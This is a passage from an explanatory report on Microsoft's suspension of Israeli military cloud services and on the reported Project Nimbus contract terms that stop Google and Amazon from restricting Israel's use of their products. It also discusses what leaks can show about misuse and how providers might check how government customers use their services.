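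Microsoft's business with the ministry has shrunk. Globes estimated in May that defence computing units had moved a significant part of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft mainly with simple products such as office software. The ministry's contract was due for renewal at the end of 2026, and both sides reportedly wanted to continue on a smaller scale. The suspension explains only part of the shift, since Israel was already moving government work to Amazon and Google. Globes' *Microsoft appoints Nati Amsterdam Israel general manager* (2026) describes civilian ministries making the same move.

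On 7 December 2026, the Dutch group The Rights Forum and the campaign organisation Eko asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate an app that Palestinians must use to request Israeli military permits to work, travel for medical care or visit family. They allege that Microsoft servers in the Netherlands run some of the app's core functions (Anadolu's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app*). Their complaint again depends on records from a whistleblower inside Microsoft. The same day, a coalition of legal groups warned Microsoft for a second time that its remaining contracts probably contribute to violations of international law (Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026)).

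### Project Nimbus

Google and Amazon may not be free to do what Microsoft did. In 2021 they won Project Nimbus, a contract to supply cloud services to the Israeli government, and agreed to set up data centres in Israel to give foreign regulators less control over the data.

The Intercept (2024) quoted a 63-page overview of the contract from the Israeli government's procurement site. According to the overview, Israel "adjusted" Google's and Amazon's service agreements, and the adjusted terms "are the only terms that shall apply". In October 2025, the three outlets behind the Unit 8200 story reported on leaked Finance Ministry documents, including a finalised version of the contract. Their report, republished by The Wire, says the contract forbids the companies from restricting how Israel uses their products, even when a use breaks their terms of service.

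| | Microsoft's contract | Project Nimbus, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Which terms apply | Microsoft's standard terms | Terms adjusted by Israel |
| Can the supplier stop a use that breaks its own rules? | Yes, and it did | No |
| Where the data is | Mostly the Netherlands, with some in Ireland and Israel | Israel |

Google disputes part of this account. In May 2024 it told The Intercept (2024) that ministries using Nimbus agree to follow its terms of service and Acceptable Use Policy. It also said the work was "not directed at" secret or very sensitive projects, or at military ones involving weapons or intelligence. When asked about the adjusted terms that December, Google replied that "Nothing has changed" and wouldn't discuss the contract further. Amazon declined to comment on the May story. EFF criticised Google for not publicly resolving the contradiction.

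Both of Google's statements could be true. Ministries might formally accept Google's policies while the adjusted contract stops Google from acting on a breach. The statement that the contract is "not directed at" military work describes its purpose but doesn't forbid such work. But a ban gives little protection if the supplier has promised not to enforce it. The reported clause goes further than the US military's demand for "all lawful uses", because it would protect Israel even when Israel breaks the rules it accepted.

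Custom infrastructure and custom terms also have different effects. Unit 8200 had its own area of Azure, which made its work harder to see, but Microsoft could cut it off because the ordinary terms still applied. Under Nimbus, the custom contract terms matter most.

### Would other approved customers be caught?

We can't infer from one case how many approved customers misuse what they buy. Suppose 100 governments have custom deployments, ten of them misuse theirs, and each misuser has a one-in-ten chance of a leak large enough to force a review. On average, one case would become public, the same number as if only one government misused its deployment and a leak was certain.

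Leaks on this scale are probably rare. The reporters had 11 sources and a cache of documents, at a time when Microsoft's employees were protesting and 60 of its investors were demanding a review. A police force using a custom system to follow local journalists probably wouldn't attract that much attention, so the absence of similar stories about other governments is only weak evidence that they behave better.

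Vetting would have made no difference here, because Microsoft knew who the customer was. It treated the unit as a prized customer, and estimated in internal documents from 2023 that the partnership would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. A sales office with that much revenue at stake has a financial reason not to ask what the audio files are for.

The suspension may also make future suspensions harder. *Microsoft's Kill Switch Over Israel's National Security*, an opinion article from the Israel Democracy Institute, treats it as a vulnerability in the country's defences and calls for decisive action. Other governments could reach the same conclusion and demand contracts like Nimbus before putting sensitive work on a foreign company's servers. A provider that wants to keep the power to suspend would then have to turn down some of its largest customers.

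Providers could still make better use of their existing records. When an intelligence agency rents an unusual amount of storage or computing, someone outside the sales office could ask in writing what it is for, and ask again each year. The agency might lie, but a written answer would give the provider a specific claim to check against its records, and a false answer would be grounds for suspension even if nobody opened the agency's files.
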